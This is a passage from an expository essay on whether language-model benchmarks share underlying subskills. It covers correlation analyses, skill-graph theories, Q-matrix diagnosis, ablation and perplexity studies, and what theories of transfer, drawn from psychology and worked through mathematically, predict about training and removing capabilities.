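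The differences between the pairs are more informative, since the arithmetic fixes only the average correlation. The remainders correlated at 0.59 for MATH and GPQA Diamond, 0.53 for GSM8K and HumanEval, and −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. The same grouping appears in the scores from which Krakauer removed only the time trend, and subtracting an average cannot have created it there. Those scores correlated at 0.90 for GSM8K and HumanEval, 0.86 for MATH and GPQA Diamond, and 0.47 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond.

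If scale affected every subskill equally and the benchmarks had nothing else in common, these correlations would be similar. The grouping is therefore weak evidence that some benchmarks share subskills that others do not use. It is weak because it comes from 19 models and from pairs that stood out after the analysis. No second component passed Krakauer's parallel analysis, although that test is conservative when one component is so large. The grouping could also arise without overlap if developers who work hard on school arithmetic also work hard on programming.

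### What a better study would need

A more informative study would use models trained with the same amount of compute. Scale would then contribute little to the correlations, so r₀ would be close to zero and the correlation between two tasks would be close to the fraction of subskills they share.

The models should also belong to one family, with the same design and training method, and differ mainly in their training data. Public leaderboards are unsuitable because, as Hardy and colleagues point out, many entries are modified versions or mixtures of a few original models, so thousands of entries amount to far fewer independent observations. Researchers would do better to train their own small models on different mixtures of text, such as more programming in one and more history in another.

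Researchers would have to choose the mixtures carefully. If five kinds of text always fill the whole training budget, more of one means less of the others, and the amounts correlate at −0.25 on average for the same reason as Krakauer's remainders. This could make skills seem to interfere with each other when the only tradeoff is between the amounts of training text. Researchers could avoid this by setting the amount of each kind independently and filling the rest of the budget with unrelated text.

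Comparing matched models would also require much longer tests. If a model answers half of the questions correctly, the random error in its percentage score is about 5 points with 100 questions and 1 point with 2,500. An error of 5 points matters little on a leaderboard if scores vary as much as in Ilić and Gignac's sample, where the standard deviation between models averaged 20 points. Among matched models, the standard deviation might be only 2 points. A true correlation of 0.5 between two tasks would then appear as 0.07 with 100 questions per task, and as 0.40 with 2,500.

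If training a new family of models is too expensive, researchers can fine-tune existing ones and adjust for their overall quality. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) describes one such method, which involves fine-tuning a model on one data set, testing it on several others, and subtracting from each score the part that performance on the original data set predicts. The correlations between the remainders show whether models that do unexpectedly well on one new data set also do so on another. But if the original task uses the same subskills as the new ones, the subtraction will hide some of the overlap researchers want to find.

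Even in a well-designed study of matched models, researchers could mistake a shared source of data for a shared subskill. A model trained on a programming textbook written in English learns about both programming and English prose. Models trained on more such books might get better at both writing programs and summarising novels, even if the two tasks used entirely separate subskills. To test whether the tasks share subskills, researchers would have to improve a model at one without giving it more practice at the other, and see whether both scores rise.

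## Can the subskills that language tasks share be described and measured?

Thomson never had to say what a bond was, because his formula uses only the number of bonds that two tests share. But a developer who wants to predict how training will affect a language model needs a list of subskills and a record of which tasks use each one. Some theorists have described how such a list might be organised without saying which subskills belong on it. Others have tried to identify the subskills by labelling test questions, disabling parts of a model, or searching ordinary text for clues.

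### Skills drawn at random

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from the same random draw as Thomson. They divide language into short pieces of text and assume that understanding each piece requires a set of skills, their word for subskills. In a classic example, city councilmen refuse some demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". To understand this, a reader has to resolve the pronoun "they", understand "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations.

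Arora and Goyal represent the theory as a skill graph, a diagram with skills on one side, pieces of text on the other, and a line from each piece to every skill it needs. Each piece needs k skills, chosen at random from the full list.

In Thomson's terms, a single piece of text has very low richness. With 10,000 equally common skills and eight per piece, the richness is 0.0008, and two pieces have only a 0.6% chance of sharing a skill. A benchmark of a thousand pieces would be much richer, drawing on about 55% of the skills. Two such benchmarks would correlate at 0.44 across models if the skills varied independently and the scores were simple sums of them.

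Competence on a skill is a model's success rate on questions about a randomly chosen piece of text that needs the skill. Competence on a group of two to k skills is the model's success rate on questions about a randomly chosen piece that needs all of them. The questions are multiple-choice, such as "Who feared violence?" If a piece needs five skills and the model fails because of one, the error counts against all five. Arora and Goyal accept this because it means they don't have to define what a skill is.

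Arora and Goyal connect competence to the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. Part of the loss is unavoidable, since most sentences could continue in several ways. The rest, the excess loss, reflects what the model has failed to understand. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs, describe how the excess loss falls as models grow. In the one they use, increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves it. They assume that errors on the questions fall at the same rate as the excess loss.

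### Why combinations improve along with single skills

Suppose that a model makes mistakes on a fraction θ of the pieces. The errors might fall on a few skills or spread thinly over many, and Arora and Goyal make no assumption about which pieces the model gets wrong. But the random draw limits how concentrated the errors can be, because each of those pieces involves k skills from all over the list. They prove that at least a fraction 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ, provided that

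kθ × D(αβ, α) > H(θ)

Here H(θ) = θ log(1/θ) + (1 − θ) log(1/(1 − θ)) reflects how many different sets of pieces the model could get wrong. D(x, α) = x log(x/α) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − α)) reflects how unlikely any one of those sets is to affect a fraction α of the skills β times as much as the average. When the left side is larger, this unlikelihood outweighs the number of sets, so such a set almost certainly doesn't exist.

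For example, if a model fails on 5% of the pieces and each piece needs eight skills, at least 80% of the skills have an error rate of 16.5% or less. If each piece needs 16 skills, that limit falls to 13%. Text that mixes more skills should therefore lead to more even competence across skills at the same loss. This prediction fits the intuition that a college textbook teaches more than a primer, although Arora and Goyal know of no scaling study that tests it.

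The same argument applies to combinations of skills. If the loss halves, pairs of skills have the guarantee that single skills had before, and if it halves again, groups of four have it. Each tenfold increase in scale therefore doubles the number of skills that a model can reliably combine.

The average error rates make the reason clearer. If we choose a random pair of skills, and then a random piece that needs both, the result is a random piece, so the average error rate over all pairs is 5%, the same as over single skills. Every piece that tests one skill tests it together with seven others, so competence on a single skill, as Arora and Goyal define it, already includes the ability to combine it with others.

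The model cannot have been trained on most of these combinations. Ten thousand skills form about 10²⁷ groups of eight, while a large training set has about 10¹³ words or parts of words. The theorem does not explain how a model learns to handle new combinations. It assumes that the loss keeps falling on new text, and since most new text contains new combinations, this implies that the model can handle them.

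That conclusion depends on the assumptions. Real skills cluster, since a passage that requires knowledge of enzymes probably requires other biology too. Arora and Goyal allow for separate bodies of text, such as news and science, but within each of them skills are still drawn at random. Scaling laws describe the total loss, so they don't determine how quickly a model improves at mathematics. Multiple-choice questions also can't test every skill. For instance, a question about irony tends to explain the joke in one of its answers.

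### Testing combinations with Skill-Mix

*Skill-Mix* (2023) introduced a test based on this theory. The model being tested receives k skills from a list and a topic such as gardening or duelling, all chosen at random, and must write a short text about the topic that shows all k skills. A strong language model then grades the text. The number of possible combinations grows so quickly with k that a model is unlikely to have seen many of them. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) used a stricter version, which gives no credit for a skill if the text mentions it by name.

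Larger models can generally handle larger values of k, as the theory predicts. But conjunctive scoring would produce the same result without any special ability to combine skills. If a model shows each skill correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it has at least an even chance of success with up to six skills. At 95%, it can manage 13. Halving the failure rate roughly doubles the number of skills, which is the rate that Arora and Goyal derive.

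*Skill Neologisms* (2026) tests combination more directly. It used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that was bad at two of the Skill-Mix skills, both forms of argument. The model learned a separate artificial word for each skill. When a prompt contained both words, the model usually showed both skills, though it had not practised them together. Two skills in one model are a small sample, but the result is hard to explain if models learn each combination separately.

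### Skills with prerequisites

In Arora and Goyal's theory, as in Thomson's, no skill depends on another. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, Nayak and Varshney (2024) instead arrange skills in levels. A model learns concepts from text. It acquires a skill once it has learned a relevant concept and has all of the skill's prerequisites from the level below. Two skills on the same level become linked once they occur together often enough in training. The model can also combine skills that have never occurred together if a chain of links connects them.

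This produces sudden jumps in ability. When skills have fewer than one link each on average, they form only small, isolated groups. Above that threshold, one large group appears and quickly absorbs most of the others. If c is the average number of links and γ is the fraction of skills in the large group, then

γ = 1 − e^(−cγ)

A task that needs m skills from this level succeeds whenever all m belong to the large group, so its probability of success is at least γᵐ. The table gives the results for a task that needs four skills.

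| Average links per skill | Skills in the large group | Chance that all four skills are in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 12% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 94% | 78% |

Prerequisites delay the jump at higher levels, because two skills can link only if the model has all the prerequisites of both. If each skill has three prerequisites and the model has a 90% chance of having each one, it has all six only 53% of the time. Performance on a task that draws on skills from several distant levels improves in steps with plateaus between them, so a plateau may be a sign that another improvement is coming. In Arora and Goyal's theory, by contrast, competence improves gradually.

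Overlap is also asymmetric in the layered model. Losing a basic skill undermines the advanced skills that depend on it, but not the other way around.

Nayak and Varshney chose the number of levels and prerequisites to illustrate these effects rather than estimating them from a real model. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that skills emerge in much the same order during the pretraining of different model families, which is some indirect support for prerequisites. Prerequisites would explain a stable order, but so would differences in how common the skills are. Arora and Goyal's theory has no prerequisites, yet it implies that models master common skills first.

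Both theories treat a task as a set of skills, but two different tasks could use the same skills and place different demands on a model. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes each task as a diagram of steps, where each step uses a skill and passes its result to later steps. The simplest tasks repeat one skill in a chain, harder ones chain different skills, and the hardest have branches that split and merge. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that success on such tasks depends on matching each skill to the right step. Tredoux similarly objected to bonds on the grounds that something has to organise the steps of a complex problem.

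### From a table of skills to an estimate of mastery

Educational researchers record which skills a test uses in a table called a Q-matrix. It has a row for each question and a column for each skill, and the researchers mark the skills that each question needs. The overlap between two questions is the set of skills marked in both rows. Here is an invented example with four arithmetic questions.

| Question | Parsing sentences | Tracking quantities | Multiplying | Model's answer |
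|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | | | Right |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | | Right |
| 3 | ✓ | | ✓ | Wrong |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Wrong |

A cognitive diagnosis model is a statistical method for inferring a test-taker's skills from their answers. The simplest kind assumes that a test-taker either has or lacks each skill, and needs every skill marked for a question to answer it. It also allows for slips and lucky guesses. Suppose that a test-taker with all the necessary skills still slips 10% of the time, and one who lacks any of them guesses correctly 20% of the time. If all eight combinations of skills are equally likely at the start, these answers imply an 87% chance that the language model can parse sentences, a 76% chance that it can track quantities and a 10% chance that it can multiply.

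*From Scores to Skills* (2025) applied this approach to language models in finance, using a table that experts drew up. The approach is hard to extend to large benchmarks. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) identifies building the table by hand as the main obstacle in education, and benchmarks can have thousands of questions. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the number of skill combinations also doubles with each added skill. With 100 skills, there are about 10³⁰ combinations.

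### SkillEval

*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) built the table automatically and replaced all-or-nothing mastery with a score between 0 and 1. It used 9,523 questions from five benchmarks and answers from 3,811 models. GPT-4o mini read each question and listed the skills it needed, producing 13,276 different phrases. Arda and colleagues then grouped phrases with similar meanings into 100 skills. A neural network estimated each model's mastery of each skill from its answers, constrained so that more mastery could never lower a predicted score.

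Three engineers checked 780 of the pairings between questions and skills. For 84% of these, at least two engineers agreed with the pairing. They judged only whether each listed skill was necessary, not whether the list was complete. When Arda and colleagues retrained the network from a different random start, the new estimates correlated at 0.96 with the old ones. For a rival method without named skills, the correlation was at most 0.43, even after they aligned its results. But every run used the same table, so the agreement between runs doesn't show that the table is right.

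A more demanding check uses questions that the network has not seen. For each model, estimated mastery correlated at 0.73 on average with accuracy on these questions, but some of this correlation might only reflect that good models do well on most skills and questions. Arda and colleagues therefore compared different models on each of the 41 skills with at least ten unseen questions, and removed the part of the correlation that each model's other scores could explain. For comparison, they shuffled the unseen questions among the skills within each benchmark.

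| Scores held constant | Correlation with real skill labels | Correlation with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.02 | not reported |

Most of the 0.35 comes from differences between benchmarks, since shuffled labels produce 0.22. The remaining signal is real but small, and it almost disappears once we account for each model's scores on the 38 subtasks that the benchmarks' makers had already defined. The estimated skills largely duplicate those subtasks. For example, 1,836 of the 1,880 questions for one skill, judging the truth of nested statements, come from a single benchmark.

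Language models may still have subskills. If most questions about a skill belong to one subtask, holding that subtask's score constant also removes the evidence for the skill. But a skill that links otherwise different tasks would be the most useful discovery for predicting transfer, and SkillEval provides little evidence of one. When Arda and colleagues left two benchmarks out of training, predictions for individual questions in them were no better than chance.

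Two of their examples show how skills combine. A puzzle about people trading books needs one skill for following events and another for following objects. A writing instruction needs one skill for word limits and another for dialogue in Urdu.

| Question | Both skills | First skill only | Second skill only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading books | 74% | 33% | 22% | 10% |
| Writing instruction | 93% | 97% | 42% | 12% |

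The figures are the percentages of models that answered correctly. The puzzle comes close to requiring both skills, whereas the ability to respect word limits is enough for the writing instruction. These are two selected questions, and models with both skills may also be better in other ways.

Arda and colleagues also looked for skills that tend to occur together. Of the 55 models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials, but only 52 of the 167 that had mastered the divisibility rules had mastered dice rolls. They found 304 such one-way links. These could be Nayak and Varshney's prerequisites, but a single general ability would produce the same pattern, because a model strong enough for a hard skill would usually also be strong enough for an easier one. Most of the links also depend on how mastery is defined, since only 29 remained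 under both a stricter and a looser definition.

### Disabling parts of a model

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to find out which abilities models actually use to answer questions, whereas a table of skills records those the questions appear to need. They chose ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recall of facts, from a theory of human intelligence and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. When ten volunteers with university degrees were shown a sample of the questions, they identified the intended ability 92% of the time.

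Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each of a model's parameters mattered for each ability, by multiplying the parameter's value by the sensitivity of the loss to a change in it. They set the top 1% to zero, leaving alone the attention layers, which carry information between words. Finally, they ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks and calculated the impact:

impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − score from guessing)

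An impact of 0.1 means the model lost a tenth of its advantage over guessing. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Smallest impact | Largest impact | Average of the ten abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.05, deductive reasoning | 0.33, semantic relationships | 0.19 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.09, deductive reasoning and recall from the text | 0.13, inductive reasoning | 0.11 |
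| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.04, temporal reasoning | 0.09, recall of facts | 0.07 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.01, recall of facts and common sense | 0.04, analogies | 0.02 |
| LogiQA (logic) | −0.01, recall of facts | 0.03, temporal reasoning and common sense | 0.01 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities and that programming draws on the most. Their experiment comes closer to testing overlap than any correlation between scores does, because it changes one model and observes the effect on several tasks. But it is unclear whether each change disabled the intended ability, because disabling the parameters for quantitative reasoning harmed school arithmetic less than disabling those for any of five other abilities, including recalling facts and drawing analogies.

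Some of the impact may be general damage. Kim and colleagues validated their method by asking the volunteers and by showing that damage to the attention layers was much worse. Neither check tested the effect of disabling the same number of parameters at random. On MBPP, disabling any of the ten abilities has nearly the same impact, as we would expect if any damage of this size had a similar effect.

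The answer format also matters. Averaged over the ten abilities, the four benchmarks that require a written answer have impacts between 0.07 and 0.19, while the six multiple-choice benchmarks have impacts between 0.01 and 0.04. A program fails if any line is wrong, so a programming test would be sensitive to small amounts of damage even if it used no more subskills than a multiple-choice test.

Two other details weaken the evidence. When Kim and colleagues disabled recall from the text, accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. By their formula, the impact is 0.33, but their full table of results lists 0.09. They also report an average similarity of 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the profiles of three models, and take this as broad agreement. But by their formula, profiles of random numbers would typically score about 0.8.

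### Predictability as a signature

Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild*, measured how well 32 models predicted individual words in ordinary text, including web pages, books and computer code. They used perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to the word that appears. If models that predict certain words well also do well on a benchmark, those words may indicate what the benchmark requires.

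Wu and colleagues started with nearly 17 million words in context and kept the 2% whose perplexity was most closely related to scores on a given benchmark. They then added words from this set one at a time to a formula that predicted the scores, stopping when another word no longer improved the prediction enough. The selected words, usually about 30, are the benchmark's signature. To compare two benchmarks, they averaged each model's perplexity on each signature, after adjusting for the model's perplexity on text in general, and correlated the averages across models.

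The study compared 89 benchmarks by their scores and by their signatures. Scores correlated strongly for almost all pairs of benchmarks, and more strongly when two benchmarks had the same question format or came from the same collection. The signatures did not have this bias. They correlated at 0.29 on average for benchmarks with the same purpose and at 0.11 for benchmarks with different purposes. Mathematics and logic correlated at 0.21, more than most pairs with different purposes. Programming was the most isolated.

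With 32 models, a formula that uses 30 words can fit almost any set of scores, so there is a serious risk that a good fit is due to chance. However, the method predicted the scores of models left out of the fitting with an average error of about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for guessing the average score. But almost any measure of a model's general quality would also improve on that guess. The pattern of overlaps was fairly stable when Wu and colleagues chose the words by other statistical methods, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between the resulting maps. When they took the words from a different collection of text, the correlation was 0.90.

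The size of the overlaps is harder to interpret. Adjusting for each model's general level removes some of the effect of shared scale, but it also means that a correlation of 0.21 does not imply that two benchmarks share 21% of their subskills. The comparison also averages together words that predict high scores when models find them easy and words that predict high scores when models find them hard. Signatures for logic contain few words that seem related to logic, so they don't give developers a list of subskills to train.

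### Are the subskills found or imposed?

If these methods detected the same subskills, they should produce similar maps of which benchmarks overlap, but their maps differ on two points where we can compare them.

| | Arda and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 100 named skills | 10 named abilities | About 30 words per benchmark |
| Who or what chose the units | A language model and a grouping algorithm | Researchers, from a theory of human intelligence | A statistical search |
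| Programming | Not included | Draws on the most abilities | Overlaps least with other tasks |
| Following instructions | Overlaps least with other benchmarks | Not included | Overlaps strongly with logic |

The studies disagree about programming on a benchmark they both used, MBPP. Both findings could be true if programming used a little of everything and also many subskills that no other benchmark requires. Fragile scoring could also explain Kim and colleagues' result. Both studies measured instruction-following with IFEval, but they compared it with partly different tests, so that conflict is less direct.

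The choice of labeller affects the units. Arda and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o mini label some questions with and without seeing their solutions. The two sets of labels shared only 37% of their words, compared with 73% for two runs without solutions, and another language model's judgements did not clearly favour either set. A question may not have one correct list of skills, because people and models can solve it in different ways. Fitting the table to the answers would avoid the need for a labeller, but *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (2026) points out that an algorithm that improves the fit cannot explain why a question needs a skill.

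Instructions to the labeller can also determine the result in advance. Arda and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to reject broad labels such as "reading comprehension" and "logical reasoning", and to prefer skills that fewer than 100 questions in 10,000 would share. This makes the labels more informative, but it excludes the subskills most likely to be shared by many tasks, so a map based on these labels cannot show whether broad subskills exist.

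There is also no obvious level of detail at which to divide abilities. Adding might be one subskill, or it might be several, including carrying digits and lining up columns. Suppose there are 1,000 small subskills, and two tasks each use any given one with a probability of 2%, independently of each other. We can combine the subskills into larger groups and say that a task uses a group if it uses any subskill in it.

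| Number of units | Small subskills in each | Share of one task's units that the other also uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 20 | 33% |
| 10 | 100 | 87% |

The same tasks overlap hardly at all when skills are defined most narrowly and almost completely when they are defined most broadly. The ten broad abilities that Kim and colleagues chose would therefore tend to show more overlap than the 100 skills in SkillEval, even if both methods worked perfectly.

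The scores don't show which grain is best. Arda and colleagues tried seven numbers of skills between 50 and 500, and their accuracy at predicting answers to new questions barely changed. Thomson thought the grain of the bonds was a formality, which is largely true for correlations because the size of the pool cancels out, but the grain matters for training. If practice in carrying digits improves long multiplication but not single-digit addition, a developer who treats all arithmetic as one subskill will wrongly expect both to improve. Arda and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on their one-way links between skills, and say that establishing real prerequisites would require fine-tuning models on one skill at a time.

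## If subskills overlap, what should training one task do to the others?

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, trained people on one skill and tested them on others. They proposed that practice on one task improves another only to the extent that the two share parts, which they called identical elements, such as a habit of moving the eyes along a line of print. Thomson got the word "bond" from Thorndike, and an identical element is in effect a bond that two tasks share.

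In their main experiment, five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both an e and an s, until they had improved considerably. Before and after practising, they also marked words containing other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A among random capitals. The improvement carried over only in part. Accuracy improved most clearly for words with s and p, where the share of words found rose by 19%, and for words with e and r, where it rose by 13%. Each of these pairs shares one letter with the practice pair, and the pages looked like the practice pages. On pages with a different type size and line length, accuracy fell, though least for e and r.

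These experiments were small, and people often do better on a test because they have taken it before. Eight people who had no practice took three of the tests twice and were 5 to 14% faster the second time, although they missed more words. That is enough to account for some of the apparent transfer. For example, after 90 minutes of marking verbs, one person needed 18% less time for verbs, but only 3% less for other parts of speech and 4% less for words with particular letters. Thorndike and Woodworth called their experiments rough and hoped that later ones would show exactly which elements the training had changed.

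### How much of a gain transfers

We derived the following predictions from Thomson's model; they are not published results. They assume that training can strengthen bonds. Thomson thought people acquired some of their bonds through education.

Suppose that task A uses n_A subskills, task B uses n_B, and n_AB of these are in both. The score on each task is the average strength of its subskills. If training on A raises each of A's subskills by an amount d, A's score rises by d. Only the shared subskills of B improve, so B's total strength rises by n_AB × d and its average by n_AB × d / n_B. The transfer share is the gain on the untrained task divided by the gain on the trained one:

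from A to B: n_AB / n_B

from B to A: n_AB / n_A

The gain on B from training A therefore depends on the fraction of B's subskills that A also uses. In a pool of 1,000 subskills, A might use 600 and B 200, with 120 in both. Training A then gives B 120/200, or 0.6, of A's gain, while training B gives A only 120/600, or 0.2, of B's gain.

The correlation between the two tasks doesn't show this asymmetry. Thomson's formula gives 120/√(600 × 200), or about 0.35, which is the geometric mean of the two transfer shares, √(0.6 × 0.2). Two tasks that each shared 35% of their subskills with the other would have the same correlation, but training would transfer equally in both directions.

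We would also expect an overlap of 120 if both tasks drew their subskills at random, since 60% of B's 200 subskills would then be in A. The transfer share would then equal the richness of the trained task, whatever the other task is. Training on tasks that use many subskills should therefore produce broader gains than training on tasks that use few.

The units also matter, because studies of people usually report gains in standard deviations, and a task that averages fewer subskills has a larger standard deviation. Suppose the subskills vary independently across people, each with a variance of 1, and training raises each trained subskill by 0.1.

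| Trained task | Gain on A (points) | Gain on B (points) | Transfer share in points | Gain on A (SD) | Gain on B (SD) | Transfer share in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 2.45 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 1.41 | 0.35 |

When gains are measured in standard deviations, the share that transfers from one task to the other equals the correlation between them, in either direction. If practice strengthened all of a task's bonds equally, psychologists could look up the expected transfer in a table of correlations.

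Real training is unlikely to strengthen all of A's subskills equally. If practice on A strengthened only the 120 shared subskills, A would gain 0.2 × d and B would gain 0.6 × d, so the untrained task would improve three times as much as the trained one. If practice strengthened only the subskills that B doesn't use, B would gain nothing. The correlation of 0.35 is compatible with both outcomes.

Under conjunctive scoring, transfer also depends on B's weakest subskill. Suppose A and B each need five subskills and share three of them, and every subskill works 80% of the time. Each task then succeeds 33% of the time. Training that raises all of A's subskills to 90% improves A by 26 percentage points and B by 14, a transfer share of 0.53. If one of the subskills that only B needs works just 10% of the time, the same training improves B by less than two points, and the transfer share falls to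 0.07.

### Training only private subskills

To improve A without changing B, a developer would have to train only the subskills that A uses and B doesn't. In the example, these are 480 of A's 600 subskills, so raising them gives A 80% of the gain from full training and gives B none.

This quickly becomes harder with more tasks to protect. Suppose there are ten other tasks, each using a random 20% of the pool. The chance that none of them uses a given subskill is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Only about 64 of A's 600 subskills are then private, and training only those gives A 11% of the full gain. The table shows the share of A's subskills that stay private in other cases.

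| Richness of each other task | 1 other task | 10 other tasks | 30 other tasks | 100 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 0.1% | Almost none |

People use a language model for far more than 100 tasks. If each task drew on even a random twentieth of the subskills, training that improved one task would also change performance on at least one other.

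A developer might accept small side effects on other tasks. Among the ten tasks that each use 20% of the pool, 38% of A's subskills are used by at most one other task. Training only these subskills gives A 38% of its full gain and raises each of the other tasks by about a fifth as much as A. Training all of A's subskills would raise each of the others by three-fifths as much as A.

The calculation changes if subskills are clustered. Suppose half of A's subskills come from a general pool that all ten other tasks use, and half from a pool that only tasks in A's subject use. Two of the ten are in that subject, and each task uses 20% of any pool open to it. Then 11% of the general half is private, as before, and 0.8², or 64%, of the subject half is private, which makes 37% overall. Clustering protects tasks in distant subjects, but it can concentrate the side effects on similar tasks. If the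 two tasks in A's subject each used 60% of the subject pool, only 16% of the subject half would be private. A developer who wanted to change a model's knowledge of toxic chemicals might find French easy to protect and ordinary chemistry difficult.

Coaching people for exams poses a similar problem, because it may improve their test scores without improving the schoolwork the tests are meant to predict. Thomson worried about coaching for his own selection tests. According to Deary and colleagues, he calculated in a 1952 lecture that if one child in five received coaching, and it worked as well as some people claimed, only about 5% of admissions would be wrong.

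### Removing a task

Under additive scoring, deleting all of A's subskills also deletes 120 of B's 200, so B loses 60% of its strength, while deleting all of B's subskills reduces A's strength by only 20%. Removing a narrow task therefore does less damage to the other task than removing a rich one. A developer could protect B completely by deleting only the 480 subskills that A doesn't share with B, but A would keep a fifth of its strength, which might be too much if A is dangerous.

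Conjunctive scoring, where a task succeeds only if all its subskills work, makes it much easier to remove one task without harming another, but a careless removal also does much more harm. The table shows how the scores of two tasks change when a developer lowers some of their subskills from working 90% of the time to 10%. Each task has five subskills, three of which they share.

| Subskills lowered | A, additive | B, additive | A, conjunctive | B, conjunctive |
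|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| One private to A | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| One that both use | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| All five of A's | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Lowering one private subskill nearly eliminates A under conjunctive scoring and leaves B untouched. Under additive scoring, the same change barely affects A.

This method needs at least one private subskill, and A may not have one. If ten other tasks each use a random 20% of the pool, each of A's five subskills has an 11% chance of being private, so there is a 43% chance that at least one is. The removal would be easy to reverse, because the other four subskills still work as well as before and restoring the fifth would recover the whole ability. The method would also fail if the model had another way to do the missing step. Process overlap theory allows for this, since one process can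 compensate for another in the same domain.

### What one general ability predicts

In Spearman's model, training on A can affect B only by raising g. The loadings of A and B would be 0.77 and 0.45, the square roots of 0.6 and 0.2. If training on A raised only g, B would gain 0.45/0.77 = 0.58 times as much as A, in standard deviations. Strangely, training on B in the same way would help A 1.73 times as much as it helped B. If the tasks instead share subskills, and training on a task strengthens all of its subskills evenly, the untrained task gains 0.35 times as much as the trained one, whichever task is trained.

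A measured transfer share would seldom decide between Spearman's theory and the bonds model, because a follower of Spearman could explain any share from A to B between 0 and 0.58, including 0.35, by supposing that practice also improved the ability specific to A.

Comparing the gains on the untrained tasks is more informative. If training works only through g, those gains should be proportional to the tasks' loadings on g, whichever task people practised. In the earlier example, each test drew half of its bonds from a general pool and half from a verbal or a spatial pool, so all the tests had equal loadings on g. Strengthening all the bonds of one verbal test should raise another verbal test by 0.5 of the trained gain, in standard deviations, and a spatial test by 0.25. Training on a spatial test should reverse the two figures. If training worked only through g, the untrained verbal and spatial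 tests should gain equally in both experiments. A model with g and group factors could also explain the reversal, so this comparison tests whether training works through g alone, not whether g exists.

Lowering A by two standard deviations through g would also lower B by 1.15 standard deviations, and a developer could do nothing to prevent that drop.

### Near and far transfer in people

Psychologists have tested these ideas mostly with cognitive training, in which people practise demanding tasks in the hope of improving their abilities more widely. In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala define near transfer as improvement in a domain closely related to the one trained, such as geometry after algebra, and far transfer as improvement in a loosely related one, such as Chinese after algebra.

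*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is the broadest summary and combines the results of earlier meta-analyses. The table gives its results for working memory training. An effect of 0.30 means trained people improved by 0.30 standard deviations more than the control group. Active control groups did another engaging task, which guards against people improving because they expect to. The last column also corrects for publication bias, the tendency of studies that find no effect to stay unpublished.

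| Tests | All control groups | Active control groups | Active control groups, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (near transfer) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Reasoning, speed, language and others (far transfer) | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The correction is biased towards zero, since Sala and colleagues often chose the estimate closest to zero when their tests found no clear effect. But this makes little difference to the conclusion about far transfer, because the effect was only 0.03 before the correction. They found similar results for music lessons, chess, video games and exercise games. Gobet and Sala report that far-transfer effects across all the programmes ranged from 0.04 to 0.19 before adjustment, and from −0.03 to 0.02 with active controls and the correction.

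These results count against the hope of raising g by practising a demanding task, and equally against the idea that practice strengthens all of a task's bonds evenly. Suppose people gain one standard deviation on a memory task that correlates at 0.4 with a reasoning test. If practice strengthened all the memory task's bonds evenly, reasoning scores would rise by 0.4 standard deviations, but the data show almost no transfer that large. Gains on the trained task are often large. *Limited training and transfer effects in older and young adults* describes the usual pattern in older people as large gains on the trained task and small or no near transfer.

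Both accounts can explain the absence of far transfer by supposing that practice mostly strengthened private bonds or specific abilities, as with the people who learned to repeat 70 digits but still only about seven letters. A few weeks of practice may also be too little to change much of whatever the tests share.

Near transfer is more useful for distinguishing between the accounts. In Spearman's original model, training that raises scores on memory tests by 0.19 must work through g, so it should raise reasoning scores by a similar amount if the tests have similar loadings. It raises them by about 0.01. Memory tests must therefore share something that doesn't affect reasoning. This could be a set of bonds, a group factor for memory, or a trick that works on several similar tests. Sala and colleagues think that higher memory scores may reflect skill at a class of similar tasks rather than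 better memory. Such a trick would still be an identical element in Thorndike and Woodworth's sense.

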